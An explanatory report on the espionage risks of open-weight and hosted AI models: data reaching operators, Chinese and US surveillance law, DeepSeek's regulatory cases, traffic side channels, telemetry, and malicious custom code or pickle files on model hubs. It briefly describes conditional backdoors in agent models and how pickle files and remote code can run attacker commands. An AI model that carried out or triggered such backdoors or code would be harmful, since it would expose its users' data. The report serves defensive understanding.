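# Open-weight AI models and intelligence collection: what a release reveals, and to whom

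## What is published when model weights are released?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model outputs for a given input. An open-weight model can run on the user's own machine, so nobody else has to see what the user types. Most well-known AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are instead hosted models, which run on servers the user does not control. Users reach them through an app, a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A hosted model has to receive a question to answer it, so someone else's computer always gets a copy of what the user typed.

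The strongest open-weight models now come from China, where the law obliges companies to help with state intelligence work. Open-weight models seem to pose less of an espionage risk than closed ones, but some analysts and legislators in the United States suspect that the free downloads carry a hidden risk. Whether they do depends largely on what the downloads contain.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradient of openness, from models that nobody outside the developer can use to models that anyone may download under varying licences. Many people think a model is "open source" only if the developer also shares the training data and training code, which few developers do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source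 AI requires. There are exceptions, such as a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and code of a national model, but people who download a model usually get the weights without a record of what went into training them. As a result, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the original developer's decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model.

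### The files in a release

A release looks like a folder on a model hub, a website that stores and distributes model files. Hugging Face runs the main hub, and ModelScope is a Chinese alternative. The weights make up nearly all of the folder's size.

Most developers now store weights in a format called safetensors. According to the specification on docs.rs, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a plain-text header, which lists each block of numbers with its name, number format, shape and position. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. For instance, a block of shape 1 × 16 × 256 in a 16-bit format holds 4,096 numbers and takes up 8,192 bytes. The file has no place for instructions to the computer, and according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, loading it cannot run arbitrary code.

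Developers used to distribute weights in Python's "pickle" format, which can carry commands that run when somebody opens the file. Hugging Face designed safetensors as a safer replacement, then joined two other AI organisations, EleutherAI and Stability AI, in commissioning an outside security audit. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw that would let a file execute code. The audit covers only the file format, not how a model behaves once it is running.

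The weights come with some much smaller files. A configuration file records the model's dimensions, such as how many layers it has. A tokeniser file lists the fragments of text, called tokens, that the model works with, and gives each one a number. If the model's design is too new for the standard software, the developer may add custom code, and Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* explains how. This code can do anything an ordinary program can, so the company's widely used Transformers library does not run it by default. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* tells users to enable it only if they trust the source and have read the code.

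The last item in a release is the licence, which has legal force but no technical effect. Licence terms have loosened. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba restricted some versions of its 2024 model Qwen 2.5 to research, and that DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3, released the same year. In 2025 both companies moved their main releases to standard permissive licences (Apache 2.0 for Qwen3, MIT for DeepSeek R1) that allow almost any use, modification or resale.

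### How a downloaded model produces an answer

A lawyer with a small open-weight model on a laptop can turn off the Wi-Fi and ask it to summarize a contract. A program called serving software loads the weights, runs the calculation and shows the result. It usually comes from someone other than the model's developer.

The serving software first passes the request and the contract through the tokeniser, which turns the text into a list of whole numbers, one per token. For each token, the software looks up a row of values in the weights. It then uses arithmetic to process these rows through the model's layers in order. In each layer, it multiplies them by large tables of weights, applies a few fixed mathematical functions, and mixes some information from earlier tokens into each position.

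What comes out at the far end is a score for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. If z_i is the score of token i, the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T, the "temperature", is a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the list, and does the whole calculation again to get the next. A page of summary takes several hundred rounds. When the software picks a special token that marks the end of an answer, it stops, converts the numbers back into text and puts the text on the screen.

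The weights never access the network during this loop. They are one of two inputs to a multiplication that always produces a list of scores for text fragments, and none of those scores is an instruction to open a connection. If the model produced a web address, it would appear on the lawyer's screen as text. To send data, a program has to request a connection from the operating system, and the programs on this laptop are the serving software, any custom code that came with the release, and whatever else the lawyer has installed.

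Ferrari (2026) writes in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that open models on the user's own hardware "do not send anything anywhere." This is true of the weights, but too broad for a working installation, because someone had to download the files from a server and the surrounding software may send data itself.

It is also too broad for agents. An agent is a model connected to software that carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The model specifies an action with a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a command to run or a service to contact. If the lawyer gives the model a web-search tool and turns the Wi-Fi back on, the model may output a request to search for the name of the other party to the contract. The model still only produces text, but the software acts on it and sends that name to the search service. Backdoors (behaviour trained into a model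 that appears only under a chosen condition) are a much more concrete worry in this setting than on a laptop with no connection.

### Who handles the model, and who sees what

Six parties come up often in arguments about open weights, and conflating them causes much confusion. The developer trains the model. The hub distributes the files. A host runs the model on its servers for other people. An adopter is the person or organisation that chooses the model and puts it to use. An end user is whoever types into the resulting system. The releasing state is the state with legal power over the developer.

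A case from 2026 shows how these roles can be split among different parties. Ferrari reports that Microsoft was evaluating a fine-tuned version of DeepSeek V4 on its own Azure cloud as a cheaper engine for one of its Copilot agents. Under that arrangement, DeepSeek would be the developer, China the releasing state, and Microsoft both the adopter and the host. The end user would be an office worker whose documents would go to Microsoft and who might never learn where the model came from.

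DeepSeek also hosts its models and sells access through an API, so a company that "uses DeepSeek" may or may not be sending it data. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, gives the example of a startup that builds an internal coding assistant on DeepSeek's API. Every request sends pieces of the startup's code to the provider's servers in China. If the startup ran the same model from downloaded weights, the code would stay on its own systems.

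Self-hosting means running downloaded weights on hardware that the user controls. Depending on the size of the model, that hardware can be a laptop or a room full of servers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at four bits, or half a byte, per weight, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory to hold them. Laptops can run only smaller models, including cut-down versions of the large ones.

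Adopters often change the models they download. They may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, such as a law firm's past contracts. The result is called a derivative model, as is a model made by compressing a released model or merging several. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, links models more loosely and makes it harder to label a model by country. For example, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, has disclosed that part of the training of its open-weight model Inkling drew on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

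### Three questions inside the word "spying"

Fedasiuk's article shows how easily the risks of using a hosted service can be attributed to downloaded weights. It warns that users of Chinese models in general hand over proprietary code and business strategy, "fragments of which are deposited directly into systems accessible to China's security services." Some paragraphs later, it acknowledges that most users of China's open-weight models run them locally. Running a model locally deposits nothing in those systems, so the warning applies to the hosted services.

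Most people take spying to mean that a release would send information from its users back to the developer or the releasing state. Judging from the loop above, the places to look for such a channel are the host, the serving software, any custom code, and the tools an agent can reach.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights, including rivals, may be able to learn secrets from them, because models store some of their training text and can reproduce it. This exposes people who appear in the training data, as well as the developer. Adopters are also exposed if they fine-tune a model on confidential records and then publish the result. The developer's nationality makes little difference to these risks.

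Intelligence agencies can also use a released model to translate, sort and summarise material they have collected by other means. The release gives them a free tool but passes no secrets in either direction. A Chinese agency can use an American model this way as easily as an American agency can use a Chinese one.

A model running on a machine with no network connection sends no information about its user to anyone. It may still reproduce someone's personal details from its training data, and its user may be using it to analyze intercepted messages.

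### Who releases strong weights, and how many people use them

Chinese developers, chiefly Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, have led open-weight model development since 2025. In mid-July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked fourth among all models, open or closed, on a widely used index that Ferrari cites. Western developers have been trying to catch up, and Thinking Machines, Mistral, Meta, Nvidia and Reflection all released notable models in autumn 2026.

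凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's autumn survey, puts the lag between open-weight models and the best closed models at two to five months. The gap varies by test. On one software-engineering test, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 each solved 69% of tasks, against 74% for the top model. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

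The most careful count of downloads is in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and sorts them by where the developer has its headquarters. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, including 942 million for Qwen, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

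Counts of derivative models show a similar pattern. In its spring review, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, and 凤凰网 reports that the number had passed 170,000 by the end of November. Of the 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026, 49.3% were built on Chinese models, according to a think-tank study reported in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026).

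None of these figures counts people. Lambert and Brand define a download as any request to the server that holds the model files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds one download each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds only one in total. As a result, small models, those with fewer than ten billion weights, make up about three quarters of the tracked downloads. Surveys measure actual use more closely. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers said they used open models, 71% said they used closed ones, and half said they used both.

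The other popular measure is traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to hosts. Mozilla found that eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and that Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Because every request goes to a host's server, OpenRouter's figures cover hosted use of open-weight models, with the exposure that entails, but not self-hosting.

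The most useful figure for assessing the risk of spying would be the share of people using Chinese models who run the weights themselves rather than send their text to a server in China. Fedasiuk states that most users of the open weights run them locally, but gives no figure. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that good figures are hard to get because anyone with enough hardware can run an open model, and no central source of data covers all use.

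## What can a state learn from people who use a hosted model?

Anyone who uses a hosted model gives its operator a copy of what they type, and the operator's government can usually demand it. This applies equally to OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. According to Semafor, the China technology expert Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and runs the server, not who made the model. A company using DeepSeek's model has to consider American legal demands if the host is American, and Chinese ones if it uses DeepSeek's own API.

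### What reaches the operator

A request usually contains far more than the latest question. A language model has no memory of earlier exchanges, so something has to supply the whole conversation again each time the user adds a line. Either the user's software sends it or the operator adds it from its own records, and the operator has it in both cases. A typical request gives the operator:

- the prompt, plus any instructions that the customer's software attaches to it
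- attached files, often in full, even if the question is about one paragraph
- the earlier conversation
- account details, such as an email address, phone number or payment record (for an API, a key that identifies the paying customer)
- an IP address, which shows the user's rough location and often which organisation's network they are on
- the time of the request

A single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can contain up to 100,000 words, about the length of a novel, according to Fedasiuk.

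The timing and network addresses of requests can be informative even without their text. Over a few weeks, an operator could work out when a firm's staff start work, roughly how many of them use the tool, and when they have a deadline. A burst of requests from a foreign ministry's network late on a Sunday night would also be worth knowing about.

The operator sees less about individuals who use its model through another company's product. If a startup builds a chatbot on DeepSeek's API, requests normally come from the startup's server, with the startup's key. DeepSeek gets the text but not the end user's IP address, and it can identify the person only if the text reveals who they are. The end user may not know that DeepSeek receives the text at all. DeepSeek's current privacy policy (DeepSeek, 2026) doesn't cover people who use other developers' products, and leaves it to those developers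 to tell them what happens to their data.

### A coding assistant's daily disclosure

Coding assistants probably disclose more than any other common use, because they send files without anyone choosing to paste them in. Suppose a developer asks one why a payment test is failing. The question is ten words long. The assistant adds its standing instructions, the test, the source files involved and the error log, which brings the first request to, say, 10,000 tokens. The model then asks for another file, the assistant sends it, and the exchange goes on. If each further request adds 2,000 tokens and repeats everything before it, n requests send a total of

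10,000n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2

tokens. For twenty requests this comes to 580,000 tokens, of which 48,000 are distinct and the rest are repeats.

A firm with fifty developers who each run five such sessions a day would send the operator 145 million tokens a day, or 12 million after removing the repeats within each session. Colleagues open many of the same files, so if three quarters of the 12 million is also duplicate material, 3 million tokens remain from the first day. At ten tokens a line, that is around 300,000 lines of code.

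Every input in this illustration is an assumption, and a real firm's figure could easily be several times higher or lower. The flow of new material would also shrink after the first few days, but by then the operator would have seen much of the code the firm was working on, and it would keep seeing changes as developers made them. The error logs might interest an intelligence service more than the code does, since they show what is broken. If the assistant opens a configuration file, it may send passwords too.

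### How a government gets the data from the company

Critics of Chinese AI cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 more than any other law. Under Article 7, in the translation Fedasiuk uses, companies "must support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work." The article applies to every organisation and citizen, and also requires them to keep secret what they learn of intelligence work. Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to ask for this help. Neither article requires a court warrant or exempts foreigners' data. The more specific Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data for national security or a criminal investigation, although the officials are supposed to go through a strict approval process first.

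Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 adds. It requires cooperation "in accordance with law", and the next article requires the agencies to respect human rights, so it can be read as a general civic duty that other statutes limit. But a Chinese company has no independent court in which to enforce those limits against a security agency, so it would probably comply with a demand, and nobody outside would hear of it.

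American intelligence agencies can also use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets the government compel American communications and computing companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Congress added the section in 2008 and has to renew it every few years. The collection must be for foreign intelligence, a much broader purpose than investigating crime or terrorism. A special court reviews the programme's rules each year but does not approve individual targets. The government may not target Americans under this law, though it does collect their messages when they communicate with a target.

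An AI company that stores and processes its customers' text probably falls within the law's definition of a provider. The orders are secret, so it is unknown whether any AI company has received one. A company can contest an order before the special court, as Yahoo did unsuccessfully under the 2007 predecessor of Section 702.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 deals with criminal investigations, though people often mistake it for a surveillance programme. It requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce data that they control, even if they store it abroad. Investigators need the same warrant, court order or subpoena as they would for data in the United States. For example, if a German firm used an American company's model on servers in Frankfurt, an American prosecutor with a valid warrant could obtain the firm's chats from the provider.

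Ordinary litigation can reach the same records. In January 2026, as Ferrari recounts, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement. In 2025, a magistrate judge in the same litigation had ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The news organisations are private parties, so neither order gave the conversations to the state. But the orders showed that a court can override a provider's promise to delete data. De-identification also protects chats imperfectly, because people describe themselves in what they type.

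American and Chinese law differ less for a foreign user than for a citizen. No warrant requirement protects a French engineer from either country's intelligence agencies. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States, largely because of Section 702 and related surveillance. The EU approved a replacement in 2023, after the American government added safeguards and a body to hear complaints. It has approved nothing similar for China, and European regulators cited this when DeepSeek became popular.

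### What regulators and researchers found at DeepSeek

DeepSeek has been open about storing users' data on servers in China, though not about every company that receives it. BGR quoted the company's statement about storage in January 2025, when the app became popular. Digiday's *A deep(er) dive into DeepSeek’s privacy policies* reports that the policy also covered chat history, IP address, device model, operating system and keystroke patterns. Keystroke patterns are the rhythm of a person's typing, which can help to identify them.

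The company has since rewritten the policy at least twice, and each version has kept the provision for storing data in China. The current text, last updated on 10 February 2026, allows DeepSeek to share personal data with public authorities if it believes in good faith that this is necessary for certain purposes. DeepSeek keeps what users type for as long as they have an account, and sometimes longer. It also now uses more kinds of data to improve its services and train its models. For European users, DeepSeek (2025) listed four kinds, including their input and device information. The 2026 version lists seven, adding account details, location and cookies.

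Most privacy policies of large AI companies have similar clauses about authorities and training. The difference here is which authorities can ask.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first, writing to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it. The Garante found that registered users in Italy could still log in through the website, and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order establishes breaches of EU law, such as inadequate information for users and the lack of an EU representative, but the Garante relied on DeepSeek's privacy policy for the fact that data was stored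 in China and had not inspected any servers or traced any data. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) lists later investigations in twelve other European countries.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission learned more, because DeepSeek cooperated. According to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the commission found that between 15 January and 15 February 2025 DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States, without asking for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies was Volcano, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It received the text of users' prompts as well as device and network information.

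The transfers to Volcano came to light in documents that DeepSeek submitted during the investigation, according to an official quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek said that it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience, and that Volcano was legally separate from ByteDance's other operations. The commission replied that there was no need to send the prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. The commission also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts that Volcano already held. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that by the end of April, DeepSeek had published a Korean-language policy and its app was back in the stores.

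News reports often repeat the commission's estimate that the transfers affected 1.5 million people. The figure looks too high. DeepSeek had about 50,000 daily users in South Korea over a period of about thirty days, and 50,000 × 30 is 1.5 million. If that is how the commission reached its number, it counted a person who used the app every day as thirty people. The true number could be as low as about 50,000.

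The German case concerned what could happen to the data in China. Like the Garante, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025), a state regulator, relied on DeepSeek's website for its description of the data, which covered all text entries, chat histories and uploaded files, along with location, device and network information. Under EU law, a company that sends personal data to a country whose data protection the EU has not approved must show that it can protect the data there to a European standard. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek had not shown this. Chinese authorities have extensive rights of access to companies' data, and users have no effective legal remedy. On 27 June 2025 Kamp declared the transfers unlawful and reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both companies declined to block it, according to the regulator's *Jahresbericht 2025*,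 and the regulator said it would file a complaint about the refusals.

EU law requires the company to prove that the data is safe, and DeepSeek failed to do so. None of these regulators therefore had to show that a Chinese official had read any of it.

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz looked for weaknesses in DeepSeek's public-facing systems. They mapped about thirty of its internet subdomains and found open ports on two of them that led to a database with no password, which anyone with a browser could query. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with users' chats in plain text, secret API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz says it found the database within minutes, limited itself to listing what was there, and told DeepSeek, which quickly secured it.

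A million log entries represent far fewer than a million conversations, since one exchange can generate many entries. Wiz did not count the users affected or find out who else had accessed the database. It found the database so quickly that an intelligence service in Moscow, Washington or anywhere else could have done the same, without any legal power over DeepSeek. The company's weak security may therefore have exposed its users to more governments during those few weeks than Chinese law did.

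### Has Chinese intelligence obtained the data?

People in this debate often conflate three claims that have very different levels of evidence. DeepSeek certainly sends users' text to servers in China. The company says so, and the South Korean documents confirm part of it. China almost certainly has the legal power to demand that text. There is much less public evidence that a Chinese intelligence service has obtained it.

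The most direct allegation came in June 2025, when a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with Beijing's surveillance apparatus and had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations (Taipei Times, 2025). The official spoke anonymously, so outsiders have no document or named witness to check. The American government may well have intelligence it cannot publish, but it was also in a trade war with China and had reasons to want DeepSeek to look bad.

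The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek "funnels Americans' data" to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company. CyberScoop quotes the committee's conclusion that the website and app act as "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". It also quotes the committee's more cautious statement that DeepSeek "can function as" an intelligence asset, which fits the evidence better.

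Fortune (2025) reported that security researchers had deciphered a heavily disguised script on DeepSeek's web login page and found connections to China Mobile's systems, which meant that the page could send some login information there. The researchers saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, but they could not rule it out for other users. A confirmed transfer would give the state one more place to collect the data, but it would be weak evidence of spying, because China's main telecoms operators are all state-owned and a Chinese web service can hardly avoid them.

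DeepSeek's answers to the Italian and South Korean regulators cover jurisdiction, consent and its choice of contractors, but not whether Chinese agencies have asked for users' chats. China's Foreign Ministry has said that the government takes data privacy seriously and would never ask a company to collect or store data illegally. That statement does not cover the case where DeepSeek collects chats lawfully and an agency then demands them under the National Intelligence Law, because that is legal under Chinese law.

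The lack of public proof should reassure users only a little. A company that received a demand would have to keep it secret, so outsiders would expect to see no evidence even if agencies were reading the chats. People know that the US National Security Agency obtained emails and other data from Google, Microsoft and Yahoo under Section 702 because Edward Snowden leaked documents about it in 2013 and the government then confirmed the programme. Nobody has leaked anything similar about DeepSeek, or about intelligence collection from American chatbots.

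Whatever the answer to this question, a company would be reckless to send valuable secrets to a server where a foreign security service can demand them in secret. A student who asks DeepSeek for help with calculus has much less to worry about.

### What an eavesdropper can infer from encrypted traffic

A state can also learn about users without getting data from the operator. An internet provider or an agency tapping a cable can see which service someone is connecting to, when, and how much data passes in each direction, but it cannot read the prompts because apps and APIs encrypt their traffic.

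*Whisper Leak*, a November 2025 paper by Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft, showed that an eavesdropper can guess what some encrypted chatbot conversations are about without decrypting them. Most chatbots send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it, with each piece in its own encrypted packet or small group of packets. Encryption hides the words but barely changes their length. The eavesdropper can therefore see a sequence of packet sizes and the gaps between packets, and this sequence tends to differ between an answer about tax law and one about pancakes.

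To test this, the researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They mixed these with about 11,700 unrelated questions, sent them all to 28 models from the main providers, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations using only the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies. For many of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a standard measure that combines how many targets a classifier finds with how often the conversations it flags are real targets.

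Real surveillance is harder because very few conversations are about any given topic. The researchers therefore estimated performance with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the target topic. They reported that, for many models, a classifier could find 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. An agency would miss most of the people it was looking for but could be confident about the ones it found.

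The test is too small to support the claim of "no false alarms". If a classifier makes no mistakes on 11,700 unrelated questions, its true error rate could be as high as about one in 4,000 (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the sample size). At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce two or three false alarms. If one genuine target were mixed in with them, a classifier that finds 10% of its targets would have a one-in-ten chance of catching it, so about 4% of its alarms would be right. The real figure may be far better, but finding out would take a much larger sample.

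The attack also requires the eavesdropper to choose a topic in advance, collect training examples from the same model, and retrain when the provider changes the model. It never recovers the text. It would suit a government that controls the local internet providers and wants a list of people who may be asking about a banned protest or an illegal abortion. That government is more likely to be the user's own than that of the country where the model was made, and it would not need the operator's help.

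The researchers told the providers about the attack before publishing. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, which disguises its true size. Mistral added similar padding, and xAI also added protections. In the researchers' tests, this kind of padding, sending several tokens together, and injecting fake packets each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. Users whose provider has not added these protections can turn off streaming where the software allows it. The answer then arrives all at once, and an eavesdropper sees little more than its total length and how long it took.

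## What can the releasing state learn from people who run the weights themselves?

A developer receives no prompts, answers or files from people who run its weights on their own hardware, unless something else on their machine sends them. The releasing state therefore cannot get this material by demanding it from the developer, though it could get app users' chats that way.

As on the lawyer's laptop, the weights cannot open a connection, so anything that leaves the machine must leave by some other route. This is true regardless of the developer's honesty or nationality. Jason Martin, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer, also says in Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* that a model installed on a company's own premises will not send data to China by itself.

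The argument does make some assumptions about the rest of the installation:

- Opening the model file does not run commands hidden in it.
- Any custom code that came with the release is harmless.
- The serving software does not report what users type.
- The model has no tools through which it could send text out, which is often untrue of agents.
- Strangers cannot reach the server from the internet.

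A firewall that blocks every outgoing connection stops the file, the code and the serving software from sending data out, even if one of them is malicious. Keeping strangers out requires a separate rule for incoming connections. Blankvoort (2026), in *The benefits of open-source AI*, correctly writes that people who run a model locally can ensure that it passes nothing about their conversations to third parties, but someone has to set up that protection.

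### What a download gives away

Anyone who downloads a model from a hub gives the hub an IP address, the name of the model, the time and, if they are logged in, their account. How much of this reaches the developer depends on the hub. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, organisations on a paid plan get daily download counts for each of their models. They can pay extra for a log with one line for every request, showing the time, the model, the country, the region or city, and the program that made the request. The log replaces the account name or IP address with a hash, a scrambled code that the developer cannot turn back into the original.

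A hash hides the account's name but can still link its downloads. Hugging Face sells these logs partly so that developers can count unique downloaders, which works only if an account always produces the same hash. A developer could therefore see that one unnamed account in Canberra downloaded three of its models in an evening and came back for every update. That would usually not help identify the user, but it might if the account were in a small town with one large defence contractor.

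The hub itself has more information. In *Analytics for model downloads*, an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, James asked who was using a particular model and was told that, for privacy reasons, the company did not log which user downloads which model. That no longer seems accurate, because the request logs contain hashed account numbers, and Hugging Face's *Download Analytics* describes a page where an organisation's administrators can see how much each of their own members downloads. Hugging Face is an American company, so American courts and agencies could demand such records, while Chinese ones would find them much harder to obtain.

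Alibaba runs ModelScope, so anyone who downloads a Qwen model there reveals their IP address, and possibly their account, to the model's developer. A cautious adopter can get the same weights elsewhere. Fedasiuk notes that dozens of mirrors and third-party platforms carry DeepSeek and Qwen. A hub's operator also can't tell from its logs how many people use a model once an organisation has downloaded it.

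### People who tell the developer who they are

Some developers release gated models, which users can download only after submitting a form. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains what the form collects. Users must agree to share their username and email address with the developer, who can also ask for other details, such as their company, country and intended use. The developer can export a list of everyone who requested access, with names, email addresses and request times. Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, so a company's interest in a model appears under an employee's name.

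Such a list would be far more useful than a download log to an intelligence service that wants to know who is building what. But the best-known gated releases are American, including Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, while DeepSeek and Alibaba have generally let people download their main models without filling in a form. American companies therefore probably learn more about foreign users from gating now than Chinese companies do. For example, in a public *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, someone whom Meta had refused access to an image model said they were affiliated with a Chinese technical university and working on robotic manipulation.

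Licences can require registration too. When Meta first released Llama 2, users had to apply through Meta's website. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which now cover most of the main Chinese releases, do not require users to register or notify anyone.

People also disclose information when they ask for help. A bug report on a model's public page may include error logs, hardware details and the prompt that caused the problem. Adopters who publish a derivative model usually name the base model, which lets Hugging Face count the models built on Qwen. If a hospital publishes a version of Qwen fine-tuned to write radiology reports, Alibaba can find out what the hospital is working on, but so can everyone else.

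All of these records overrepresent people who do not mind being seen. An organisation with secrets can download a model once from a mirror, ask nobody for help and keep its derivative models private. Even a popular developer may know very little about its users. In the forum thread that James started, the publisher of a model with a million downloads complained that they could not answer when people asked how it was used. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* likewise says that open weights in general end up in systems "the releasing lab will never observe."

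The little information that gets through could still matter for a few targets. An agency that knows of a weakness in a particular model would want to know which ministries run that model.

### Serving software that reports back

Many programs send their makers telemetry, meaning data about how people use them. vLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to run models on their own servers, collects anonymous usage data by default, according to its *Usage Stats Collection*. A sample report from an early version, 0.4.0, describes a machine in Google's cloud with 24 processors and two Nvidia L4 graphics chips. It also gives the model's design, the version of vLLM, a dozen or so technical settings and an identifier. It contains no prompts or answers.

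Users can check this because vLLM keeps a copy of the data on the machine, in usage_stats.json. They can turn the reports off by setting either VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS or DO_NOT_TRACK to 1 before starting the program, or by creating an empty file named do_not_track in its settings folder. An organisation with sensitive work should read the current list of fields in the program's source code before relying on the old sample.

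These reports go to vLLM's maintainers, not to the model's developer. The maintainers publish some of the data in aggregate, so DeepSeek might learn that its designs are popular on a certain type of chip. That would help with product planning, but it probably has little intelligence value.

Hugging Face's own tools work in a similar way. Its serving program, Text Generation Inference, reports details as fine as the graphics chip's temperature, and the "--usage-stats" option controls this reporting, according to Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics*. TRL, a library for fine-tuning, sends a single message each time someone sets up a training run. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* says the message helps the maintainers learn which training methods, model designs and hardware people use; they do not need the training text for that.

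### Code that arrives with the weights

Custom code would be much more useful to a hostile developer, because it comes from the developer and runs with the user's own permissions. To load a model that needs it, the user sets the option trust_remote_code to "True". The Transformers library then downloads the developer's Python files and runs them as it assembles the model. A malicious file could copy documents and send them elsewhere before the model answers any questions.

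*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of the 2.1 million repositories (model folders) examined on Hugging Face, or 1.74%. On ModelScope the share was 4.65%. The repositories with such code include some important models, such as DeepSeek R1.

The researchers then searched the code with YARA, a tool that looks for traces of known malware. About 7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code triggered at least one rule, but more than four fifths of the matches were for the signature of a 3D graphics file format. Many others were for signs of virtual machines, which have plenty of innocent uses. The researchers found no clear evidence of embedded malware. This is reassuring about ordinary criminals, who tend to reuse their tools, but less so about a state, which could write new code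 that matches no known signature.

A state that used a famous release in this way would take a big risk, though. The code sits in a public folder as readable text, and many programmers look through the files of a major model within days. A line that sent data to an unexplained address could ruin the developer's business abroad. Uploading a doctored copy of a popular model under another name, or hijacking a trusted account, would be safer. Siddiq and colleagues include both among their threat scenarios. Neither requires legal power over the original developer, so the releasing state has little advantage over other states in using these methods.

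Users make these attacks easier. In more than 600 online discussions, Siddiq and colleagues found many developers who believed that the trust option only let the library load descriptive data. The code can also change after someone has read it, unless the user tells the library to fetch a fixed version. Hugging Face scans every upload for known threats, but as of October 2025 the researchers had found no documentation of similar scanning on ModelScope.

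### Files that run commands when opened

Weights in the old pickle format can cause the same harm without any separate code. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved model. One instruction fetches a function by name, and another calls it. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the file fetches the function that passes commands to the operating system, then calls it with a command the attacker has chosen. The command runs while the model is loading.

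Like safetensors, GGUF, which many programs use to run models on laptops, has no place for such instructions. But when Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026, they still found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. Old models are also still heavily used. A study cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026) found that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025.

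### How many malicious files are there?

In January 2024, the security company Protect AI said that it had found 3,354 models with malicious code on Hugging Face since the previous August, according to Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024). Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Protect AI later became Hugging Face's partner. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had checked 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models.

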